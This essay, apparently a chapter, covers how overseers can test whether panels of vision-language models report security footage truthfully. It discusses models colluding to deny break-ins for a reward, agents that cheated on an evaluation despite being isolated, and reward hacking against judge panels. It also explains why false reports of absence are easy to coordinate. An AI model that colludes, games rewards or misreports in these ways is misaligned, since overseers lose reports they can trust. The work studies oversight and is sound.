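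These models are small, and the results may not hold for larger or newer ones. But the altered clips resemble the case in which the overseer most needs the microphone, when a room looks empty but someone is walking behind the shelves. If a model describes that room as silent because it looks empty, its description of the sound adds no evidence beyond the picture. Even *CrossCheckGPT*'s separate comparisons with audio and visual descriptions would then both check the claim against the picture. The overseer should give a model the soundtrack alone and ask what it can hear, so that the picture cannot affect the answer.

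### Claims that leave a trace elsewhere

Another sensor can help only if the claim is about something that affects more than the picture. Many unlocalizable claims are.

| Claim | Possible trace elsewhere | What the trace leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "No one entered." | Door switch, microphone, pressure mat | Other ways in, and people who were already inside |
| "The door opened twelve times." | Door switch | Whether two quick openings count as one |
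| "The light flickered more often towards morning." | Light sensor | Whether the lamp or a passing car caused each change |
| "The room slowly filled with haze." | Smoke or dust sensor | Haze that never reached the sensor |
| "Nothing unusual happened." | Months of logs from the same sensors | Events that none of the sensors measure |
| "The mood is tense." | Recorded voices, perhaps | What counts as tense |
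| "The picture is too grainy to use." | None | Everything |

A different sensor often helps most with claims that something never happened or happened a certain number of times, because a simple device can record one kind of event all night without interpreting a scene. A bone-density scan directly measures low bone density, which has no single place to mark on an X-ray. Blind people who check a description by touch are also using a second physical source.

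The claim "nothing unusual happened" is harder to check because no sensor measures unusualness. Logs from earlier months can show whether three door openings in a night is normal, but they can't show whether a package was left on a shelf if no sensor detects packages.

Another sensor cannot check a claim about visual style, because the claim is about the picture itself. If a model describes a photograph as dreamlike, there was no event that a microphone or switch could have recorded. Software can measure some properties of the picture, such as its grain or contrast, but those measurements come from the same recording.

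Replacing a model's claim about a picture's style or mood with one that a sensor can test leaves the original claim untested, even if the measurement is correct. A chemical analysis of the paint may show that a canvas is too recent to be an Impressionist original, but a modern painting can still be in an Impressionist style. A heart-rate monitor might show that everyone in a meeting was calm, while a photograph of the meeting still looks tense.

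## What if the models have a reason to agree on something false?

The shared errors discussed so far were accidents. In collusion, sources agree on a false report because their aims or rewards favour it.

Suppose a security firm runs the three storeroom models and loses a bonus for every break-in they report. If the firm trains the models on rewards tied to the bonus, the models may learn to report an empty room even when they have detected an intruder. This could happen without the firm intending it or the models planning it.

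Shared mistakes depend on how difficult the footage is, so the overseer can stage entries to estimate how often the models miss the same person. A dark corner hides an employee during a test as well as it hides a burglar. Staged entries may not reveal collusion, however, because it depends on what the sources stand to gain. The firm loses no bonus when a staged entry is reported, so models that respond to the bonus may report every staged entry correctly and still hide a real one.

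### What harmless tests leave out

Suppose staged entries show that the three models have the 5% shared failure rate from earlier, so that their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 14.5. Let *k* be the share of real break-ins that the models have a reason to deny, and assume that they then always deny them. On other nights they behave as they did in the tests. The chance that all three report an empty room when there is an intruder is then

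*k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.0501

On empty nights the models still agree 72.9% of the time. The table shows the resulting likelihood ratios and those for a panel whose honest errors are independent.

| Share of break-ins the models deny on purpose | Panel with a 5% shared failure | Panel with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.5 | 729 |
| 1% | 12.2 | 66 |
| 5% | 7.5 | 14.3 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 3.6 |
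| 100% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The tests measure only the first row. If the models deny one break-in in five, carefully choosing models with independent errors hardly helps the overseer. In the last row, agreement that no one entered is slight evidence that someone did, because honest models would raise a false alarm on some of the empty nights.

More tests of the same kind put no limit on *k*, because they give the models no reason to lie. If the panel catches the person in all of 1,000 staged recordings, the overseer can be about 95% confident only that the models fail together on fewer than 0.3% of such recordings. An average value of *k* could also be misleading, since the models may have most to gain from hiding the break-ins that cost the owner most.

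### What collusion requires

Sources can collude only if a false report benefits enough of them to mislead the overseer. They also need a way to settle on the same report and a low risk of exposure.

Claims of absence make the last two conditions easy to meet. "No one entered" is the usual answer and has no details to match, whereas two invented accounts of an intruder would have to agree about when he came and what he did. A false report of absence also gives the overseer no particular moment in the recording to check. A false total is a little harder to agree on because the sources must give the same number.

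Economists have studied the same problem in companies. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) describes a principal who hires an agent to work and a supervisor to report on that work. In one example, a worker makes parts and an engineer inspects a sample for faults. The principal sees only that the parts arrived. If the principal controls all the pay, they can easily get an honest report by paying the engineer the same amount whatever the report says, so that the engineer has no reason to lie. The principal can then pay the worker according to the number of faults.

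Hidden payments undo this arrangement. The worker loses money for every fault the engineer reports, so both can gain if the engineer reports fewer faults and the worker shares the extra pay. In Tirole's example, the principal could get all the engineer's information cheaply without hidden payments, but can't get any of it at any price once they are possible. The engineer is still useful if the principal can observe some other result that depends on the quality of the parts and tie the engineer's pay to it.

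Tirole noted that the hidden payment is usually a favour, not money. For example, workers might keep the peace in a foreman's workshop, and the foreman might speak well of them in return. Such exchanges are easier to sustain when the same people deal with each other for years, so Tirole expected organisations to move staff around and hire outside auditors. The evidence was mostly anecdotal, apart from some sociological studies of French organisations. These remedies can also fail, because the auditors themselves need monitoring.

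In the storeroom, the overseer is the principal, the first model is the agent and the second model is the supervisor. If the two models rate each other's reports every night and both ratings affect their training, they could trade good ratings. The overseer could reduce this risk by changing the second model often and not telling it whose claim it is checking. But two copies of one model may have the same interests without trading anything, and changing the second model doesn't help if every available replacement has the same interests.

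Kessler's *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (2000) found that the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's report is "hard" information, evidence that a supervisor can conceal but not forge. A frame that shows an intruder is close to hard information if nobody can alter the recording, but a report that no one entered is not, because a model that withholds the frame gives the same report as one that never found it.

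### Can an overseer make collusion unlikely?

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people could safely use question-answering systems far more capable than themselves by arranging many systems so that collusion fails. People would not need to trust any one of the systems. A later version with comments from 2025, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The last column of the table applies these conditions to the storeroom.

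| | Easier | Harder | In the storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sources | Few | Many | Three models are few |
| Effect of one honest source | Too small to matter | Spoils the false report | Depends on what the overseer does with a lone alarm |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Three VLMs may have similar rewards, while a door switch has none |
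| Communication | Free | Limited to a few channels | Blind reports limit it, if the isolation works |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions | The same panel works every night, though its models need not remember earlier ones |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared by all | Incomplete | A model need not know what else is on the panel |

The overseer has more control over the second row than over the others. Two colluding models can outvote an honest one if the panel decides by majority vote, but if the overseer checks every alarm, one honest model with a timestamp can expose them.

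Drexler also recommends giving systems opposed tasks, so that some propose answers and others look for faults in them. For the storeroom, the overseer could reward a second model for each person it finds whose presence the first model denied. The overseer could reasonably give that reward only after someone had looked at the frame, since otherwise the model would be rewarded for false alarms.

Critics object that systems much more intelligent than their overseer would find a way to cooperate if they would all gain by it, and that the overseer would have difficulty ruling this out. Even systems with different goals will usually all prefer some outcome to exposing one another, unless their goals are exactly opposed. Critics also warn that systems built to detect each other's deception must be good at reasoning about deception.

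Supporters reply that this is a general appeal to intelligence and doesn't show that collusion would survive any particular arrangement. Systems with different goals might also gain as much from siding with people as with each other. Others find Drexler's argument convincing for large, carefully designed groups of systems, but expect two very capable systems to collude in a simple debate.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the systems' decisions to collude are independent. Suppose each of ten systems would go along with a false report 90% of the time. If they decide independently, all ten go along only about 35% of the time, so adding systems is a good defence. If they all reason alike and reach the same decision, all ten go along 90% of the time, and adding more systems doesn't help.

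The isolation that Drexler's argument relies on can also fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside assessment of an incident at OpenAI that July, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Many worked together to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Their large number did not prevent cooperation, at least among agents with the same goal.

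Those agents were working on cybersecurity tasks, not reporting what a picture or recording showed. None of the studies described here was designed to test whether models collude on reports of that kind, and none showed them doing so. An overseer therefore has no measured value of *k* to put into the earlier formula.

### Rewarding agreement

If the second model is rewarded for the people it finds, it gets no reward on a night when nobody appears, whether it processes all the footage or none of it. Tirole's fixed pay removes the reason to lie, but it also gives no reason to look. The overseer might instead reward two models for agreeing, since two models that both examine the footage should usually give the same answer.

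Paying for simple agreement works badly when one answer is much more common than the other. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, describe a buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. The buyer still expects the next customer to be satisfied, and so would earn more by hiding the bad experience.

Suppose a person is visible in 5% of the one-minute clips recorded in a storeroom during a busy week. Two sources each judge 90% of clips correctly, whether or not a person is there, and their errors are independent. If both report their actual judgments, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of clips. If one always reports "nothing happened" instead, they agree on 86%. If both do, they agree on every clip, but their reports give no information about whether a person was there.

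Miller and colleagues proposed peer prediction, which pays a source according to how well its report predicts another source's report. A central program knows how common events are and how accurate the sources are. When a source reports a person, the program calculates that the other source will report one with probability 36%. When the first source reports nothing, that probability is only 10%. The program then waits for the second report and pays the first source the logarithm of the probability it had given to that report. (Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a score closer to zero is better, and the program can add a constant to make the payments positive.)

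If the other source is honest, a source that has seen a person now does better to report it, with an expected score of −0.65 rather than the −0.88 it would get for reporting "nothing happened". Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither source can gain by changing its reports alone. But both can gain by changing together. If they always report "nothing happened", each scores −0.11 per clip, compared with an average of −0.38 when both are honest.

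Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, confirm that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium of the original scheme. They show that a small modification can generally make it the best paid.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use a simpler rule that doesn't require the program to know how accurate the sources are. It subtracts the agreement that the sources would reach by chance:

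reward for a clip = *A* − *B*

*A* is 1 if the two reports on that clip match and 0 if they don't. To calculate *B*, let *x* and *y* be the shares of other clips in which the two sources reported a person, using different clips for each source. Then

*B* = *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)

Two honest sources each report a person in 14% of clips, including false alarms, so *B* averages 0.14² + 0.86² = 0.76. Their average reward, *A* − *B*, is 0.82 − 0.76, or about 0.06. If both always say "nothing happened", *A* and *B* are both 1 and the reward is zero. If they toss a coin for each clip, the reward also averages zero.

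| What the source does | What its partner does | Pay for matching | Peer prediction | Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what it sees | Reports what it sees | 0.82 | −0.38 | 0.06 |
| Always says "nothing happened" | Reports what it sees | 0.86 | −0.41 | 0 |
| Always says "nothing happened" | Always says "nothing happened" | 1.00 | −0.11 | 0 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest reporting is the equilibrium that pays the most under their rule. They also show that it is essentially the only equilibrium if each task has some chance, however small, of also being judged by a trusted reporter who is right more than half the time. In the storeroom, the trusted reporter could be a person who watches a few clips without the models knowing which.

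### What the rule assumes

The rule needs many separate yes-or-no questions, so the overseer has to split the claim "no one entered" into one question per clip. Events also can't be too rare. If an intruder appears in a single clip on one night in 100, or one clip in 36,000, the reward for honest work falls to about 0.00004 per clip. The overseer could multiply all the rewards by a large number, but almost all of the reward would then go to chance matches.

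The calculation also assumes that the sources' errors are independent. Suppose the two sources are copies that are 90% accurate and always make the same mistakes. They agree on every clip and each receive a reward of 0.24, four times as much as two equally accurate independent sources. The rule therefore increases the reward for shared errors, even though it removes the reward for always giving the same answer.

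Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that the sources don't know who their partners are, which they say rules out collusion. Their rule is meant to discourage laziness, but a source with something to gain outside the scheme may accept a lower reward. In 360 clips with 18 real appearances, two honest sources each have an expected total reward of about 21.9. If both deny one appearance, each loses about 1.1, or 5%, regardless of the value of what the intruder took.

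Under many reward rules, honesty can't score higher than a false equilibrium in which the sources swap the meanings of their answers. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) shows this for a large class of rules that don't rely on knowing in advance how likely each observation is. In the storeroom, the sources would report "person" when they saw nothing and "nothing" when they saw a person. The overseer would probably notice if the storeroom seemed occupied in most clips, but a swap would be harder to spot if the two answers were equally common.

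Later schemes have not entirely removed the problem. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes a market that pays for predictions even though the true outcome is never revealed. The market still has an equilibrium in which everyone makes the same uninformative report, because a participant who expects that report from the others does best by making it too.

People do find such equilibria. According to a review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), Gao and colleagues tested a simple version of peer prediction in 2014 with online workers who could see what each combination of reports would earn. The workers soon began coordinating on false reports that paid more. Workers whose pay didn't depend on their answers were more truthful. The experiment shows that rewarding agreement can make people less truthful, but the task took no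 effort, so it doesn't show that a fixed payment would get anyone to watch six hours of video.

A model would receive a reward during training instead of a payment. Scoring its reports after it has stopped learning gives it no obvious reason to change them.

### Training a model on a panel's approval

Developers often use language models as judges and train other models to produce answers that the judges score highly. If a panel of judges scores descriptions of the storeroom video, a VLM trained on those scores will learn to write what the panel approves, which can include descriptions approved by mistake.

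Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a simpler form of this problem, in which a program generates *K* answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. In the simplest case, each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an error that all judges share and an error of the judge's own. With *J* judges,

variance of the average score's error = shared variance + own variance / *J*

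expected disagreement = own variance × (*J* − 1) / *J*

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. The shared variance doesn't appear in the second formula, so the judges can agree closely on a badly wrong score. It's also impossible to detect the shared error from the scores alone, because they would be exactly the same if an answer's true quality were one point lower and every judge's error one point higher.

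Choosing the answer with the highest average score favours answers that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove that if extreme errors are no more common than in a bell curve, the expected overstatement, leaving aside any constant bias, is at most √(2*v* ln *K*), where *v* is the variance of the average score's error and *K* is the number of answers. With 32 answers and judges whose errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 2.63 for one judge, 2.08 for four and 1.86 for an unlimited number. Most of the possible overstatement remains however many judges the developer adds.

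They also tested five judges on 120 school mathematics problems, each with 32 answers from a very small language model. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer, but averaging the judges' scores selected a correct one for 10% of the problems. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct selections by about three percentage points, and none of the more elaborate ways of combining scores was clearly better than a plain average. The algebra doesn't depend on the type of input, but the percentages may not carry over to descriptions of video, because these were small models judging text and the generator rarely solved a problem.

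Selection can make a rare shared error common. Suppose each false description of the storeroom video has a 5% chance of being approved by every judge, independently of the other descriptions. With 32 false descriptions, there is an 81% chance that at least one is approved unanimously. An overseer who sees only that description may take the unanimous approval as strong evidence, even though the procedure generated so many descriptions that a false one was likely to pass.

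Afrin and Shihab's analysis concerns shared error, which doesn't require any judge to have a motive to mislead. But training on the judges' approval rewards the VLM for repeating their mistakes, so shared error and motivated agreement can be hard to tell apart in practice. A likelihood ratio that the overseer measured before the training may also be too high afterwards. The overseer should check the trained VLM against a source not used in its training, preferably one like the door switch, because a new panel of similar models may share the old panel's errors.

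## How can an overseer test a panel before relying on it?

So far, the storeroom example has used assumed error rates for the models. A real overseer has to measure them, and the rate that matters most is how often the whole panel supports a false claim. To measure it, the overseer needs recordings whose contents somebody already knows.

### Seeded claims

Suppose the overseer collects 300 recordings in which a person entered the storeroom and 300 in which nobody did. They mix these in with real recordings and ask the panel the usual question about each one. They then count how often all three models support "No one entered" for the 300 recordings in which someone did.

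Suppose this never happens. The panel's rate of unanimous error, *c*, could still be above zero, because a panel with a low rate gets through 300 false claims by luck with probability (1 − *c*)³⁰⁰. The Clopper-Pearson method sets the upper limit at the value of *c* for which so good a result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − *c*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *c* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

Statisticians call this limit exact because it uses the binomial probabilities themselves. The usual bell-curve approximation fails here, since with no errors it gives a limit of zero. A handy shortcut for a clean result is 3 divided by the number of false claims. If the panel makes *k* unanimous errors on *n* false claims, the limit is the value of *c* that solves

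Σ C(*n*, *i*) *c*ⁱ (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over *i* from 0 to *k*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. The last column of the table assumes that all three models support a true claim 73% of the time, as in the running example.

| Unanimous errors on 300 false claims | 95% upper limit on the rate | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | at least 73 |
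| 1 | 1.57% | at least 46 |
| 3 | 2.56% | at least 28 |
| 15 | 7.6% | at least 9.6 |

A panel with the 5% shared failure rate would make about 15 unanimous errors, so this test would easily catch it. That rate is close to the 5.2% that Chen measured across 67 language models on mathematics problems. Even 60 false claims would give about a 95% chance of at least one unanimous error from such a panel. But to support the ratio of 729 that independent errors would give, the overseer would need about 3,000 false claims without a unanimous error.

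The 73% is also an estimate. If it comes from 219 of the 300 true claims and the overseer wants 95% confidence in both numbers at once, the limits become about 68% and 1.2%. The ratio then falls from 73 to about 55.

The formula assumes that each seed is an independent test. An overseer who cuts 30 recordings into 300 clips may have only 30 independent tests, because a bad camera angle in one recording affects all ten of its clips. With 30 tests and no errors, the limit is 9.5%, and the ratio could be as low as 8.

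The seeds also have to resemble the real cases. If most of them show a person crossing a lit doorway, the 1% limit is weak evidence about dark corners. If 60 of the 300 are in dark corners, a clean result on those gives a limit of 4.9% for dark corners and a ratio of about 15. However many seeds are used, the test can't rule out that the models behave differently when a real break-in is at stake.

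### Blank and swapped inputs

The overseer can next test how much of a report depends on the input by sending the usual question with a black video or no video. If the panel still describes metal shelves and a ladder, it was not reporting what the camera recorded.

Models often describe images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 (all since superseded), described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of a kind common in evaluations, most of them did so 90% to 100% of the time.

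The overseer should remove the image without telling the models. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it scored lower on most categories of question than when they left the image out without saying so. A model told that the image is missing may therefore behave differently from one whose image failed to upload.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small open-weight models on 1,000 questions. It paired each question separately with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same type (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image of a different type. On the black and wrong images, the models answered as though the image supported the question 45% to 88% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest rate, averaging 74% for black images, 38% for wrong images of the same type and 24%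 for wrong images of a different type. The true rates are probably lower, because human annotators confirmed only about 60% of the cases that the judging model flagged.

The overseer's choice of prompt and any further training can also affect the result. In a smaller set of tests, telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly doubled its rate from 45% to 90%, evidently because a bare yes or no leaves little room for an objection. Training the same model further on ordinary questions with the right images raised the rate to 96%, so an overseer should repeat the blank test after fine-tuning a model on storeroom footage.

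Ahmed and colleagues also trained the models to decline, which cut the rate to between 3% and 18%. But the trained models refused more good images, with refusal rates ranging from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

If the claim is that no one entered, a black video is a weak test of the panel, because "no one is visible" is literally true of it. The overseer learns more by swapping in a recording from a night when somebody did enter. The panel cannot detect that the recording is from the wrong night, so the overseer should check whether the panel now reports that someone entered, not whether it flags the swap.

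An overseer who reads only text needs a reliable description of the swapped footage to do this. Ahmed and colleagues compared a judge that had a caption of the image with one that read only the model's answer. The judge without the caption reported failure rates of 70% to 98%, partly because it counted correct descriptions of the wrong image as failures.

The test is cleaner with sound, because anyone can replace a soundtrack with silence and know the right answer without listening. In *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) muted videos of accidents such as falls and crashes, or gave them sound from another video. The table shows how often each model correctly judged whether a video had sound and whether the sound matched the picture.

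| Model | Sound present, original | Sound present, muted | Sound matches, original | Sound matches, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 13.4% | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 100.0% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 4.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Omni | 66.2% | 4.2% | 88.7% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 95.1% | 0.0% | 75.4% | 37.3% |
| Ming-Omni 2.0 | 95.7% | 54.9% | 90.1% | 15.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 99.3% | 2.1% | 89.4% | 15.3% |

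These figures imply a minimum rate of shared error. The scores of the five models other than Ming-Omni on muted clips add up to 38.7%. If all five were tested on the same clips, no more than 38.7% of the clips got a correct answer from any of them, so all five were wrong on at least 61%. They were mostly wrong in the same way, by reporting a sound that fitted the picture. An overseer who tested this panel only on original videos would have found it nearly perfect.

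A removal test can also show that a model depends on the image or recording it is given. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), replacing the test images with grey ones cut the trained models' accuracy to zero. In contrast, *Mizar* (2026) reports that a very small audio model lost only about eight percentage points on one benchmark when silence replaced the recordings. Some of its remaining correct answers must have come from the wording of the questions and options.

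### Edited inputs

An overseer can edit the recording to change only the person, so that any difference in the panel's answer comes from that change. Swapping the whole recording would also change the lighting, the shelves and everything else.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes edits that erase an object from a picture, and measures how far the model's answer moves. If *p* and *q* are its probabilities for each possible answer before and after the edit, the total variation distance is

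½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

The shift in a model's answer probabilities is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other answers. Erasing a person in the background shifted one model's verdict on "The woman is wearing a vest" by 0.997. This example illustrates the test but doesn't show how models usually perform, because it comes from a selection of large shifts.

For the storeroom, the overseer takes a recording of an empty night and has an editor insert a person for ten seconds, which is only ten frames at one frame per second. The edit makes "no one entered" false. Suppose the overseer makes 100 such pairs of original and edited recordings, and all three models report an empty room on 73 of the originals. If all three still report an empty room on the edited versions of four of those 73, the inserted person did not change the panel's verdict in those four cases.

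The overseer should check that the reported time falls within the ten edited seconds, since a false alarm elsewhere in the night would also change the answer. The overseer should also insert something harmless, such as a cardboard box, into other copies of the recording. If the models report a person there too, they may be reacting to traces of the editing.

The length of the visit is worth varying as well, because a very short one can fall between two sampled frames.

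Editing software is not reliable enough to use without checking its output. *PhyCoVE* (2026) shows that current editors, when asked to insert an object into a video, often add it late, recolour something already there or add nothing. Erasing an object also leaves traces. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) excludes a driving scene if, for example, the red glare of a vehicle's taillights remains after the vehicle has been erased. Staging the event, such as by asking an employee to walk through the storeroom, avoids these problems. Edits are more useful where nobody can stage the event, as with X-rays.

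Other unlocalizable claims need different edits.

| Claim | Edit that makes it false | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "The door opened twelve times." | Remove one opening, or repeat one | Openings that look unlike the edited one |
| "The light flickered more often towards morning." | Put the hours in reverse order | Weaker patterns |
| "The picture is too grainy to use." | Use a copy without the grain | Where "too grainy" begins |
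| "Nothing unusual happened." | Insert something unusual | Everything that nobody thought to insert |
| "The mood is tense." | None that everyone would accept | Everything |

### Who can certify the seeds?

An overseer who cannot see the recordings has to rely on someone else to say which seeds contain a person. Some seeds hardly need this, because the overseer knows that a muted clip is silent, and a door switch can confirm when an employee walked in.

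Other seeds need someone to look or listen. *VoxMem* (2026), a test of how well models remember what they hear, lists ways a constructed item can fail: the cue may be too faint to hear, the question may have more than one answer, or the transcript may reveal the answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model outside the test, filtered the items. When it had only a transcript, its accuracy on the questions about sound fell from 46.2% to 4.4%, which confirms that those questions require the audio.

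Using an outside model stops the panel from choosing its own test, but the outside model may miss the same things the panel does. Suppose the three storeroom models all miss the person in 15 of the 300 false seeds. If the outside model misses the same 15 people, it will reject those seeds as failed edits. The panel then makes no unanimous errors on the remaining 285, and the overseer calculates a likelihood ratio of at least 70 instead of the true 14.5. Someone who does not work for the firm that supplies the panel should therefore look at every seed the outside model rejects.

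The overseer can test a certifier without viewing the recordings. For each of 20 recordings, they toss a coin to decide whether the editor inserts a person or a box, then ask the certifier which it was. A certifier who cannot tell which was inserted would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 right. A perfect score also shows that the edits worked, provided nothing else, such as the file name or size, revealed the answer.

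Once the seeds exist, the overseer can use the certifier's description in place of the recording. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) gives a judge that cannot hear the audio "a trusted account of what is in the clip". The overseer's verdict on the panel cannot be more reliable than that account.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Good seeds are expensive, so it is tempting to estimate the models' accuracy from their answers to real questions. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a method for estimating errors in patient records when nobody knows the true answer. For the storeroom, it would work like this:

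1. Guess which clips contain a person, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each model's error rates as if those guesses were correct.
3. Use Bayes' rule with those error rates to recalculate the probability that each clip contains a person.
4. Repeat the last two steps, using the new probabilities as the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

The method assumes conditional independence, so it credits any agreement beyond chance to the models' accuracy.

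An example shows what happens when the models share an error. Suppose 500 of 1,000 clips contain a person, but in 100 of those the person stands in a dark corner, so the room looks empty to every model. Each model also makes independent mistakes on 10% of clips, reporting a person when the room looks empty or an empty room when a person is visible. The table gives the expected results, rounded to whole clips.

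| Models that report a person | Clips | Clips with a person, by Dawid and Skene's method | Clips with a person, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 292 | 292 | 292 |
| Two | 113 | 97 | 100 |
| One | 157 | 11 | 35 |
| None | 438 | 0 | 73 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 500 |

The method estimates that each model detects 90% of people, but the true figure is 74%. It also implies a likelihood ratio of 729 when all three models report an empty room, while the true ratio is about 5.

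An overseer can't detect the mistake from the answers alone. Three yes-or-no models can produce eight patterns of answers, and their shares add up to 100%, so seven of the shares determine the eighth. The method has seven unknowns: how often people appear and two error rates for each model. It can therefore fit these answers perfectly, so the fit can't test the assumption of independence.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if errors can depend on each other in any way, a panel's answers alone are compatible with any share of true claims from 0% to 100%. This is because the panel might give each pattern of answers equally often to true and false claims, and nothing in the answers rules that out.

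An outside limit on false endorsement restores some information. Let *u* be the share of claims that the panel supports unanimously, and let *α* be the highest rate at which it does so for false claims. Then *u* can be at most the share of true claims plus *α* times the share of false ones, which gives

share of true claims ≥ (*u* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

If the panel unanimously supports 70% of real claims and the seeds limit *α* to 1%, at least 69.7% of the real claims are true, and at most 0.4% of the unanimously supported claims are false. These bounds hold only if the seeds resemble the real claims.

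Medical statisticians have extended Dawid and Skene's approach to tests that tend to fail on the same patients. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) add a hidden number for each patient that makes several tests more or less likely to detect the disease, much as lighting would for the storeroom models. They simulated five tests on 500 patients, with 1,000 repetitions for each pattern of dependence. Methods that wrongly treated the tests as independent gave biased accuracy estimates, as did methods that treated one imperfect test as perfect. An overseer makes the second mistake when they take the best model's answers as the truth.

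These extensions work best when the analyst knows which tests depend on each other. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found large improvements over assuming independence when they specified the dependent pairs correctly. When they allowed for dependence between any pair, the method did reasonably well if the dependence occurred only in patients with the disease, or only in those without it, but often failed to converge on an answer if the dependence was more complex.

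Language models are closer to the harder case. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that overlapping training data, architectures and prompts connect language-model judges in many ways at once. Okkaoglu and colleagues' method also uses only pairs of judges, which can't determine how often all the judges are wrong together.

### Spending a small budget of human checks

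A person can find errors that don't show in the panel's answers by watching some of the real clips, but watching only those on which the models disagree will miss any error that all the models share. In the table above, the models disagree on 270 clips. A person would need four and a half hours to watch them all and would find 135 people, but none of the 73 whom every model missed.

If the overseer then treated the unanimous answers as correct, they would calculate that each model detects 87% of people, when the true figure is 74%. Medical researchers call this method discrepancy analysis when they retest only the patients on whom two tests disagree. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that experts typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates. A score based on disagreement has the same limitation. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points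 out that the entropy of a panel's votes is zero whether the panel is unanimously right or unanimously wrong.

Researchers still use the shortcut to build test sets. Wen and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude mark when the visible event in each video occurred. They accepted the times on which all three agreed and had people inspect the rest. (This does not affect the muted clips, which are silent whatever the labels say.)

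The overseer should therefore spend some of the budget on a random sample of the clips on which the models agree. If the overseer watched 20 of the 438 clips that every model called empty, they would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one person.

To divide the checks, the overseer can use a standard rule for sampling from groups. If a group has *N* clips and the overseer guesses that a share *g* of them contain a person, its portion of the checks is proportional to

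*N* √(*g*(1 − *g*))

Suppose the overseer can watch 60 clips, and guesses that people appear in half of the 270 clips on which the models disagree and in 5% of the 438 that every model called empty. The rule assigns about 35 checks to the first group and 25 to the second. If the overseer finds nobody in those 25, at most 11% of the clips that the panel called empty contain a person, with 95% confidence. If the overseer used all 60 checks on that group and found nobody, the limit would be 4.9%. A person may appear for only a few seconds and can be easy to miss, so the checker should watch each clip in full.

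The overseer could use the results to drop the weakest models or adjust how much weight it gives each model's answers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that when language models judged text, adjusting the whole panel usually made better use of a limited number of labels than keeping only the most accurate judges.

Random checks are much less useful when the event is rare. Suppose someone enters the storeroom on one night in 100 and the panel misses every intruder. If the overseer reviews 60 random nights on which the panel reported nobody, there is a 55% chance that none of them contains an intruder and the panel appears to have made no mistakes. If the overseer staged a few entries instead, the panel would miss them and the overseer would see that it doesn't work.
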